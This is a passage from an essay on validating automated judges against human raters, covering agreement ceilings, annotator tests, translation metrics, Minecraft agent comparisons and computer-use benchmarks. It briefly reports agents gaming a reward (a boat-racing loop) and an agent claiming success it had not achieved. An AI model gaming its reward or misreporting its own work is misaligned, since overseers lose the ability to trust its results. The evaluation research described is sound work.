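| Four experts split two against two | 12.6% | 21.8% |
| Best possible agreement with one expert | 82% | 71% |

With three raters per item and only two possible verdicts, an evaluator can't tell these explanations apart, because the agreement between pairs determines the share of unanimous items. An evaluator who wants to know how much a judge could improve needs at least four raters on some items.

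Experts can also share mistakes, which makes their agreement with each other too high a standard for a judge. If all consultants choose wrongly in the same 20% of pairs because they overlook the wrong market size, and choose correctly in the rest, they agree with each other every time. A judge that catches the error and always chooses correctly agrees with them only 80% of the time, so it scores lower on agreement than they do even though it is more accurate.

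#### Average ratings

For scores on a scale, evaluators usually compare the judge with the average of several raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two reference points for the judge's correlation with that average. The lower one, human-level performance, is the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the others. The higher one is the correlation that an ideal judge with no noise of its own would reach.

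The higher limit is the square root of the average's reliability, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows that a model can nearly match a single human rater and still be far from the best achievable result. People rated how safe streets looked in images, and single ratings had a reliability of only 0.138. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with the average rating, about 35% of the estimated limit of 0.737. If raters are interchangeable, a typical person's rating would have a correlation of only about 0.27 with the average of the others. Collecting more ratings per image would raise the limit, the single-person correlation and the model's correlation,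 even if the model stayed the same.

### Using the same reference for people and judges

Human raters and automated judges have to be measured against the same reference, as in the matched comparison on answers in Indian languages, because the average or majority rating of several people is easier to match than one person's rating.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on whether it is compared with individual annotators or with their majority. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the image judge's weighted kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581 against each of four annotators, about the same as the human average of 0.531, but it was 0.729 against the majority of the four. Only the comparison with individuals shows how the judge would do as one more annotator.

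The correlations need a similar correction. The judge's correlation with the average of all four annotators was 0.698, while each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. An average of four is more reliable than an average of three, so the comparison favors the judge. By the formula above, the judge's correlation with an average of three annotators would be about 0.68, which roughly halves its lead over the best annotator. The researchers also picked equal numbers of images from each level of the judge's scores, which probably raised its correlations more than the humans'. The judge still looks about as good as a person on this task, but not clearly better.

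#### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for comparing a judge with human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the judge and that rater agree with the others. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three consultants and a judge have labelled the same 100 bicycle reports as fit or unfit to send. To compare the judge with consultant A, the evaluator counts, for each report, how many of the other two consultants agree with the judge and how many agree with A. If more consultants agree with the judge on 15 reports, more agree with A on 20, and the two tie on 65, then the judge is at least as good as A on 80% of the reports, and A is at least as good as the judge on 85%.

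The test subtracts an allowance ε from the human's figure because the judge is cheaper, so the judge doesn't have to beat the human outright. With ε = 0.2, the judge's 80% has to be significantly above 65%, and it is (p ≈ 0.007). With ε = 0.1, it has to be significantly above 75%, and it isn't (p ≈ 0.20). The evaluator repeats this for consultants B and C and corrects for having run three tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the consultants. Calderon and colleagues call the share of consultants it succeeds against the winning rate, which is unrelated to a system's win rate.

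They used ε = 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge is allowed to fall further short of an expert than of a crowd worker. This is reasonable if the saving is worth the loss, which only the person paying for the evaluation can decide. That person has to choose ε before seeing the data because, as the example shows, the choice can determine the result.

With plain prompts, none of six language models passed the test on a dataset in which experts compared pairs of conversations with AI systems. GPT-4o did not pass against any of the three experts, although it matched the majority verdict on 68% of items, slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other (66%). Comparing those two figures alone would have suggested that GPT-4o was equal to an expert. Most items were judged by only two experts, which made the test weak, so the failure doesn't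 prove that GPT-4o was worse.

Results also varied between aspects of a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompt. These models are now at least two generations out of date, but the differences between aspects are a good reason to run the test on each aspect separately.

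Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the raters' majority vote for labels and their average for scores. The test therefore measures how well a judge follows the consensus. If two of the three consultants approve a report with the wrong market size, a judge that rejects it loses that item. To reward the judge for being right, the evaluator has to replace the remaining raters with a better reference, such as a specialist who has checked the sources.

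#### When raters label different items

The test requires the same raters to label the whole test set, which is impractical in many evaluations. A consultant, for example, may have time to rate six reports but not a hundred. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws items at random with replacement, picks a panel of at least three human ratings for each, and replaces one of those ratings with the judge's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels, and repeats the whole process many times. The judge passes only if the results rule out, at the usual significance level, that agreement is lower in the mixed panels by more than a set margin. A good judge can therefore fail if there are too few items.

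By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement for a panel of the size the researchers used to calibrate it. If the chance-corrected agreement between people is 0.4, the disagreement is 0.6, so replacing one rating may lower agreement by at most 0.06. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share little judgement for the judge to preserve.

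Out of 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed when each judge used the best of five prompting methods. Some of the extra passes may be luck, because five attempts give a judge more chances to pass. More than half failed either way, so a team can't assume that a current model will pass on the team's own task. The test also replaces only one rating on each panel, so it doesn't measure what happens when a judge replaces all the raters and no human ratings offset its consistent mistakes.

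### When people are no longer clearly better

Machine translation has the longest record of testing judges against people, and both its judges and its systems have become good. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human raters alongside automatic metrics in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* For each test set, they took one set of professional error markings as the reference and measured how well the metrics and the other sets of human ratings agreed with it. They used only segments for which no rater had contributed to more than one set.

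The next table gives the highest human and metric scores in their main results. The "systems" scores measure how well a judge ranks whole translation systems, and the "translations" scores measure how well it ranks different translations of the same text.

| Test set | Systems: human | Systems: metric | Translations: human | Translations: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
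| English–German, 2022 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| English–German, 2023 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

In 2020, human raters were clearly better than automated metrics at evaluating translations. By 2023, the best metrics matched human raters at evaluating translation systems and did better than them at evaluating single translations. Proietti and colleagues warn against calling this human parity, for reasons that apply to any learned judge.

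A metric can agree with the reference because it has learned the habits of the reference raters or their method. In the 2024 test, the human ratings used a different method from the reference, which may explain part of their lower score. The researchers also cite a metric that Finkelstein and colleagues deliberately trained to match the raters themselves, which reached exceptionally high agreement. For single translations, the scoring formula may favour automated judges, which give finely graded scores, over people, who give whole numbers of errors. The 2023 German test had only 145 segments, and its human ratings may have been poor.

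The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart by style. One metric in the comparison measured only fluency, not accuracy, and still ranked systems as well as one of the sets of human ratings did. If all the bicycle reports were factually correct and differed only in their prose, a judge could likewise seem expert without checking any sources.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that progress depends on high-quality annotations from skilled linguists as well as on better rating methods. If the reference is only one rater's opinion per item, a judge that scores above the human raters may be better than they are or merely closer to that opinion.

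#### Human work as the reference

The other target, recognising human work, assumes that human work is better. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) checked this assumption using professional error markings from the main translation competition. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of the human segments contained at least one marked error.

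The human translation had to beat every one of a dozen or more systems to rank first, so it could lose first place and still do better than many of them. In 2024 it ranked 2nd of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and 8th of 15 from English to Spanish, and two human translations into German ranked 6th and 9th of 19. But a judge trained to treat "human" as "better" would now get many of these comparisons wrong, and it would get more wrong as the systems improved.

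Errors in human work also make automated judges less reliable when they use it as an answer key. Kim and colleagues damaged human reference translations in seven controlled ways and measured how often metrics then gave the same machine translation a higher score, which should almost never happen. Two recent learned metrics raised the score in 7% and 8% of cases on average, and in 23% and 27% when the damage was a name swapped for another of the same kind, such as one painter for another. Swapping names also reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

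One older metric, which counts overlapping characters, scored higher with the swapped name in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. Changing a name should slightly reduce the overlap, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in some other way too, and I would not rely on the exact size of this effect. Even without this result, there is a practical risk that a judge using a consultant's report as the answer key may penalise an agent for giving the correct market size when the report has it wrong.

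The competition's organisers handle this well by giving raters the human translation as one more entry among the machine translations. An evaluator can do the same with the consultants' reports. She then finds out how good the reports are, and can train her judge on the ratings instead of on who wrote each report.

### Validating a judge before relying on it

Before training a judge on the bicycle reports, the evaluator should set aside some of the reports and all the ratings from at least three consultants. If the same consultants rate both the training and test reports, the judge can learn their personal habits. She should then compare the judge with each held-out consultant by measuring both against the same remaining raters.

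*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies the same principle to each item. It uses half of the item's raters to estimate the best possible result and the other half to score the classifier. It treats a result above that limit as a warning that test labels may have leaked into training, the conditions may differ, or the limit may be wrong. This is good practice if the limit is the one for an ideal judge, because a judge may exceed the agreement between two people without any of these problems.

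The test also needs reports from agents the judge has never seen, preferably from more than one developer. The evaluator should give results for comparisons between two agents separately from those for comparisons between an agent and a consultant. The game classifiers did well only on comparisons with people, and the language model that judged literature reviews did well only on comparisons between AI systems. An average over both kinds of comparison would have hidden either failure. For each agent, she should also check whether the judge's average verdict is higher or lower than the consultants'.

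Most randomly chosen pairs will be easy, at least at first, so she has to add hard ones, where a specialist needed time and sources to find the decisive difference. The *Last Translation Benchmark* by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collects such cases for translation. Contributors submit a text that at least eight of ten machine translations get wrong, together with a correct human translation and a rule that describes the mistake. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and under the rule the judge must reject a Czech word for "nurse" that implies a woman.

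Such a rule gives the judge information that the translation systems lacked, so the judge can catch a mistake it might have made itself. An evaluator can validate her judge on hard pairs with and without the rule. If the judge succeeds only with the rule, it can check for known problems but not find new ones. Contributors choose texts on which machines fail, so results on these texts don't show how often a judge would be right on ordinary work.

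A judge also needs retesting when the mix of easy and hard pairs changes, even if nobody has changed the judge. Suppose it agrees with experts on 90% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. If 80% of the pairs are easy, its overall agreement is 83%. If the agents improve and only 30% of the pairs are easy, its agreement falls to about 66%. The evaluator should test the judge again whenever a much better agent arrives, using that agent's work.

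To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 70% to 60%, the original test and the retest each need about 360 pairs. If each comparison takes over an hour, as in GDPval, each round takes more than 360 hours of experts' time, even with only one expert per pair. Retesting only the hard pairs and the pairs on which the new agent beats the old one takes less time and can give an early warning.

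A judge needs the most frequent checks when an agent is being trained against it, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly scores highly. After each round of training, the evaluator should have held-out consultants compare some of the reports whose scores rose most, blind, with the agent's earlier reports on the same briefs. If the judge's scores keep rising but the consultants see no improvement, she should stop training the agent against that judge. Retraining the judge with the new reports and their ratings added may fix it, but she should then test it again with raters and reports that were not used in its training.

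## Carrying comparisons with people over to agents that use computers

Most of the ratings described so far concern finished work, such as a translation or a market report. An agent that uses a computer also leaves a trail of actions, and it can work badly and still produce a result that looks good. A shared folder may look tidy even though the agent deleted a contract. Researchers who build agents for video games faced this problem earlier, because playing a game is also a long series of actions. Their way of comparing agents with people is a useful model for evaluating agents that use office software.

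### The BASALT competitions

In 2021 and 2022, researchers ran the BASALT competitions for agents that play Minecraft, a game about exploring a landscape and building with blocks. Agents usually learn a game from a score that a program calculates, but the program can reward the wrong thing. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, cite a boat-racing agent that collected bonus points in an endless loop and never finished the race. They therefore set four tasks that no program could easily score. The tasks were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to build a pen in a village and lure two animals into it, and to build a house that matched the village without damaging anything.

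The organisers of the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition planned to show each rater the task description and some examples of better and worse attempts, then videos of two agents that had started the same task in the same world. The rater chose the agent that had done better, and the organisers turned the choices into TrueSkill scores. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a reasonably stable ranking of ten teams and a baseline took thousands of comparisons.

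To combine scores from the four tasks, the organisers measured how many standard deviations each team was above or below the average on each task, then averaged the results. They never divided by a standard deviation of less than 1, because doing so would have exaggerated trivial differences on tasks where all the agents were about equally bad. House building was such a task in 2021, when all the final scores were between −0.12 and 0.18.

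The data from 2022 are public. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,049 comparisons by 65 crowd workers, who spent about five minutes on each. The workers chose a winner or a draw and explained their choice in writing. They also answered questions about concrete achievements, such as whether each player had found a cave, and compared the players on qualities such as how human they seemed.

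The ranking included two human players as well as the agents. The table shows their scores beside those of the two best teams, a baseline that imitated recordings of people, and an agent that acted at random. The scores for single tasks come from *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024).

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
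|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both people scored far above every agent on every task. However, they were two of the dataset's own researchers, so they knew how raters would judge them. Their scores are an expert baseline from only two people and don't show where an ordinary player would rank.

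The scores are relative, so they also don't show how often anyone succeeded. Malato and colleagues, who built UniTeam's agent, separately measured how often agents found a cave, counting an attempt as successful if the agent spent five seconds in one. Their agent succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 24% to 33% for three agents that imitated people. Raters had also ranked UniTeam's agent, the second-best entry, above the imitation baseline, but only the separate test shows that it failed in more than half of its attempts.

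The detailed questions revealed differences that a pass/fail check would have missed. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the people did, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. Milani and colleagues also suggest using the random agent to check the raters, since it should do badly on everything except causing the least harm. Similarly, an agent that does nothing in office software will cause no damage, so a score for side effects is meaningful only alongside a score for completing the task.

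### Seeming human and doing the job well

In the Navigation Turing Test, people watched two videos and usually recognised the human player. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (*Navigates Like Me*, 2023) tried to build an agent that people could not tell apart from a human player. They watched the two older agents and noticed wild camera swings, collisions with walls and slow movement. Their new agent lost points for all three during training and could turn in finer steps.

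Crowd workers then watched six pairs of videos, each pair showing one human player and one agent, and picked the video that looked more like a person finding their way in the real world. The median worker picked the human player in five of the six pairs with either of the older agents, and in three with the new agent, the same as guessing.

The researchers counted an agent as human-like if the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%. Like Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, this rule is easier to pass when the raters are careless. The median is also coarse when each worker judges only six pairs, because workers who were right 55% of the time would usually have a median of three out of six as well. All 92 workers who judged the new agent saw the same six pairs, so the result may not hold for other recordings. But the fall in the median from five to three is large,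 so the new agent was clearly harder to recognise.

All three agents reached the goal in about 12 seconds, so skill can't explain why people recognised some of them and not others. An agent can therefore become more human-like without getting better at its task.

In 2021 the organisers of BASALT ranked human-like behaviour separately from task performance. The same team won both rankings, which is unsurprising when the agents are weak, since an agent that keeps walking into a wall looks neither human nor competent. With capable agents the two rankings could differ more. For example, an agent might correctly rename 400 files with one command, while an office worker would need an afternoon. A rater asked which performance is more human will choose the worker's, but an employer would probably prefer the agent's.

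Human-like behaviour is worth measuring when people have to anticipate what an agent will do, as with a self-driving car or a game character. For most office work, evaluators should ask whether the agent or the person did the job better.

### What the method needs in office software

To compare people and agents in this way, an evaluator has to give both the same tasks and the same starting state. Raters also need a record that they can follow and that shows side effects.

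Minecraft can recreate a world from a single number, but office software is harder to reset because emails arrive, prices change and colleagues edit files. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 26 phone apps built around one invented user. A meal ordered in one app appears as a charge in the bank app and a receipt in the mail app, and every task starts from the same stored state. People worked through all 175 candidate tasks by hand and found that 44 needed corrections, for example because a flight route did not exist. Evaluators should check their own tasks the same way, since an impossible task makes an agent look incompetent.

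In BASALT, a few minutes of video showed raters nearly everything a player did. An agent working in office software may take hundreds of steps, and a single command can change 400 files while the screen shows one line of text. Raters of such an agent therefore need a list of what changed as well as a screen recording.

Comparing the files before and after the task reveals many side effects, but not all. If an agent makes a salary folder public for five minutes and then restores the old settings, the final state looks correct. Emails and payments may leave no trace in the files. The record therefore has to include every action that reaches other people, along with any change that the person or agent later undid.

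Evaluators also need to include the human performers' work in the sample they use to test an automated judge. The judge comparisons in the four software benchmarks below used only agents' trajectories. A judge that does well on those could still fail on human work, as Qwen3 did with the literature reviews. People pause, click the wrong thing and undo it, and a judge tested only on agents' work may wrongly score this as failure.

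### Judging whether the task succeeded

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from four AI models working on websites. Six experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent had repeated actions in a loop. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

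The researchers then tested 12 automated judges, mainly on precision, which is the share of attempts that had really succeeded among those a judge passed. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and passed 83.1% of the successful attempts. The benchmarks' own fixed rules had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful attempts. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

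The published rates imply the following counts for the 1,106 trajectories in the test set, of which about 295 had succeeded.

| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 106 | About 50 | About 86% |
| Fixed rules | About 32 | About 130 | About 85% |

The fixed rules and the GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts almost equally often, but the rules passed too few attempts and the judge passed too many. Experts passed 31.3% of attempts by an agent running on GPT-4o and 22.3% by one running on Qwen2.5-VL. The rules reversed this order, passing 16.3% for the GPT-4o agent and 19.5% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent. The judge kept the order but narrowed the gap to less than four points, because it overcounted successes for both agents, but more so for the Qwen2.5-VL agent.

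Many of the judge's mistakes came from treating the agent's account as accurate. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed it. In another, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Newer judges have done better at evaluating phone tasks. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labeled 931 attempts at tasks in Android apps. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Judges using six prompting methods, each tried with five models, matched the final labels between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time.

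The gap between 70% on the web and 91% on phones exists partly because the two figures are different measures. GPT-4o's accuracy on the web was about 86%. But high accuracy was easier to reach by guessing on the web, where a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been right 73% of the time, compared with about half the time on phones. The best judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.66 on the web and 0.8 on phones, so a real difference remains.

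The best phone judge's 90.9% also can't be compared directly with the students' 88.4%, because only the judge was compared with labels that several people had agreed on. If the students were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the judge.

The best results came from a simple prompt with screenshots from throughout the attempt. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 16 sharper screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy and 192 blurry ones gave 86.6%. Among the better methods, the choice of model mattered more than the method. On attempts that nearly every method got wrong, GPT-5-mini was usually too strict, often because it relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had succeeded earlier. Qwen was usually too lenient and accepted half-finished work or ignored a condition, such as that a parking lot be the nearest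 one.

Jang and colleagues report a similar result for their simulated iPhone. Their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with people on 89% of 128 attempts, with a kappa of 0.77. But all 128 attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge also scored five other models, including itself. The check doesn't show whether it was equally strict with all of them.

### Judging how the agent worked

High agreement about success doesn't guarantee good judgement about anything else. In *AgentRewardBench*, the judges' precision in detecting side effects was between 6.6% and 14.1%. The figures are consistent with 72 attempts in the test set having side effects, in which case a judge that flagged every attempt would have had a precision of 6.5%. GPT-4o flagged more than three-quarters of all attempts, with a precision of 7.7%. It caught nearly every side effect, but the attempts it flagged were only slightly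 more likely to have side effects than attempts chosen at random.

The failure may be partly due to the question, because it is unclear which actions "could lead to" a side effect. The published agreement between experts concerns success, so it doesn't show whether two experts would have flagged the same attempts for side effects. The judges also saw only the last page of each attempt, along with the agent's actions and reasoning. But they detected repetition well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 95% of the repetitive attempts, with a precision of 83%. Repetition is easy to see in a list of actions, but to recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what each action changed and whether the user wanted that change.

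*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' work in much more detail. It divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depended on earlier ones. For every step, trained annotators recorded which subgoal the step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the whole dataset took more than 5,000 hours.

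The table compares a second person's labels with those of the best automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Judgement about a step | Kappa between two people | Person's score | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal it aims at | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether it completes the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
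| Whether it makes progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at identifying what an agent was trying to do and whether it had succeeded, but much worse at recognising progress and impossible subgoals. Its score of 61.9 for feasibility is poor, since labelling every subgoal feasible would score about 46. The judge marked the subgoal as infeasible at only 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for people. With its reasoning turned off, the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible, so more reasoning didn't help.

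The researchers suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective, which may explain part of the gap. But two people agreed closely on both, so trained people could recognise most of what the judge missed. Only OpenAI's models could process hundreds of screenshots in one request, so the study doesn't show whether another company's model would judge better.

The judge is still useful for some questions, such as how many subgoals an agent completed. Its estimates were off by only 7 percentage points per task on average, compared with 4 for a person, and it processed the whole set for about $250. But subgoal completion doesn't measure efficiency. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal and still spent more than 50 steps on actions that served none of them.

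None of the four benchmarks directly measures how careful an agent is, for example whether it opened a file before deleting it. People should judge this until a test shows that an automated judge can.

### A shared folder from start to finish

Suppose the bicycle maker wants to know whether an agent could reorganise his company's shared folders as well as his office staff can. The evaluator collects 20 folders from different departments and makes two copies of each. An office worker reorganises one copy and the agent the other. Both get the same brief, which says that a new colleague should be able to find everything, nothing may get lost and access rights must stay as they are. Both can ask questions of the same person, who gives them the same answers.

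#### Recording the work

Before and after the work, a program lists every file with its location, access rights, the links that point to it, and a fingerprint that changes if the contents do. During the work, it logs every message sent and every file that the person or agent opens, moves, changes, shares or deletes. The evaluator also records how long the person and the agent each took and what each cost.

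She plants five traps in each folder. For example, two price lists have the same name but different contents, and a contract that looks out of date is still in force. Moving one file breaks a spreadsheet that depends on it, and moving a salary folder into a public one removes its protection. The brief also contains one instruction that nobody can carry out. An office manager first works through every folder to make sure that the traps are fair and the rest of the task is possible.

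#### What the raters see and answer

Three office workers who took no part in the reorganisation rate each folder. They see the two finished versions side by side, in random order, without names or dates that reveal who did the work. To get a measure that doesn't depend on taste, the evaluator has other colleagues each search one version for ten documents, and she times them. The three raters answer two questions:

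- Which version would you rather work with, or are they equally good?
- Would you accept each version as finished?

A separate pair of raters, who know how the company handles its records, judge the process. A screen recording would show them at once which performer was the agent, so a program turns both logs into a plain list of changes in the same format. One line might read "opened both price lists, then deleted the older one". The list leaves out timing, mouse movements and the agent's own comments, which might persuade people as they persuaded the automated judge. The raters can open the old and new versions of any file. They answer three questions and mark the line behind each answer:

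- Did the performer delete, change or expose anything without a reason in the brief?
- Did the performer check enough before each change that was hard to undo?
- Did the performer report the instruction that was impossible to carry out?

Both raters judge every folder independently, so the evaluator can measure how often they agree on each question. They label only deletions, changes to contents or access rights, messages, and the points where a performer ran into a trap, because labeling every step could take days per folder. Afterwards, all the raters guess which work was the agent's. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the evaluator has to report that.

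#### Combining the answers

Three raters for each of 20 folders make 60 comparisons. Suppose the agent wins 33, ties 9 and loses 18. If a tie counts as half a win, the agent's win rate is 62.5%. The 95% margin of error is about 11 points if all 60 judgements are independent, and about 19 points if the three raters of a folder always agree. If several agents take part, the evaluator can rank them with TrueSkill and enter the office workers as players, as BASALT did.

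The win rate doesn't include losses that raters can't see in a finished folder, so she also counts the folders that are fit to use. A folder is fit to use if most raters accept it and neither the program nor the process raters find serious damage.

| Result | Agent | Office workers |
|---|---|---|
| Folders that most raters accepted | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Folders with serious damage | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
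| Accepted folders with serious damage | 2 | 1 |
| Folders fit to use | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In this invented result, people prefer the agent's folders, but the agent delivers no more usable folders than the staff do. A weighted average would hide this, so it is better to report the win rate, the share of usable folders and the damage separately, along with time and cost.

The difference between three damaged folders and one could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 15% and 5%, the evaluator would need about 140 folders on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The traps help because they give each side 100 opportunities to make a serious mistake in only 20 folders. But the rate at which performers fall into traps doesn't show how often they would cause damage in ordinary folders, which contain fewer traps.

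### Whether a judge carries over

Evaluators can apply the Minecraft procedure to office software with few assumptions, because they collect new judgements from people who look at the new work. A judge trained on human comparisons in one setting, however, may have learned features that mean something else, or nothing, in another. None of the studies above trained a judge on people's comparisons of games or texts and then tested it on software trajectories.

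In the closest test, Wang, Gu and colleagues took the judge prompt that Lù and colleagues had written for websites and adapted it to phones. Its accuracy was between 82.8% and 89.3%, depending on the model, and with two of the five models it beat every other method. This is encouraging evidence that instructions for judging success can move from websites to phones. But nobody had trained that judge on human comparisons, and in both settings it judged whether an agent finished a task on a screen. The test didn't cover moving from games to office work, or from judging success to judging side effects.

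Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on chat votes to judge answers to questions about stories, and it transferred. But those two kinds of text are much more alike than a chat answer and an agent's 300 steps in a file manager.

To save time, one of the BASALT teams labelled pairs of clips by rule, always preferring human players to agents, agents to random actions, and later clips to earlier ones. The resulting reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training an agent on it brought no visible improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but didn't contain enough information about the task. High agreement with the labels therefore did not guarantee a useful judge, even within the same game.

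Evaluators can so far only infer from similar procedures that a judge trained in one setting will work in another. To test this, an evaluator could train a judge on the folder comparisons, then use it on a different job, such as sorting a shared mailbox, where people have also compared office workers with agents. She should also have the same model judge the mailboxes with a plain prompt and without that training. If the trained judge agrees with people no better than the untrained one, the training did not carry over. She should check agreement separately for success, side effects and care, and for comparisons that include human work, because the training could carry over for one of these and not the rest.

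## Combining a few human ratings with many automated ones

Evaluators can have an automated judge score thousands of outputs for the price of a few hours of an expert's time. If they report the judge's average uncorrected, its errors become part of the result. To prevent this, they can have people rate a small share of the outputs, then use the human ratings to correct the judge's average or to replace its scores for individual outputs.

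### Correcting a pass/fail judge

Suppose that a judge passes 60% of an agent's market reports as fit to send. Its sensitivity, the share of good reports that it passes, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of bad reports that it fails, is 0.70. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

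true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, the corrected share of good reports is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. A count confirms this. If 50 of 100 reports are good, the judge passes 45 of them and 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a total of 60, which matches its 60% pass rate.

This judge overrates any agent that gets fewer than 75% of its reports right and underrates any agent above that. It also shrinks differences, so an agent that improves from 50% to 60% good reports appears to improve only from 60% to 66%.

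Dividing by 0.60 undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled reports. With 2,000 judged reports and 200 labelled ones, half of them good, the 95% interval around the corrected 50% runs from about 40% to 60%. The uncorrected interval, 58% to 62%, looks much more precise but excludes the true rate.

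If the 200 labelled reports are a random sample, the evaluator could also ignore the judge and average the labels, which gives an interval of 43% to 57%, so the judge adds nothing in this example. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the labels alone. To do better, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judged outputs and a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they treat as an easier task.

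They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. But the observed rate in that example is 30%, which this formula corrects to zero. With 2,000 judged bicycle reports, the evaluator would need about 1,300 labels for an interval that narrow. Even with unlimited judged reports, she would need about 640. If she ignored the judge, about 385 would be enough.

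### Using error rates from another system

The formula is still attractive because an evaluator could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new agent. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on every agent's work. Suppose a new agent writes more persuasive bad reports, so the judge fails only 50% of them instead of 70%. If half of the agent's reports are still good, the judge passes 70% of all its reports, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate that 67% are good. The agent seems to have improved by 17 points, though its share of good reports hasn't changed.

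*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's quality can vary widely depending on which model's answers it grades. The paper measures quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Mistral Large scored 0.38 as a judge of answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B.

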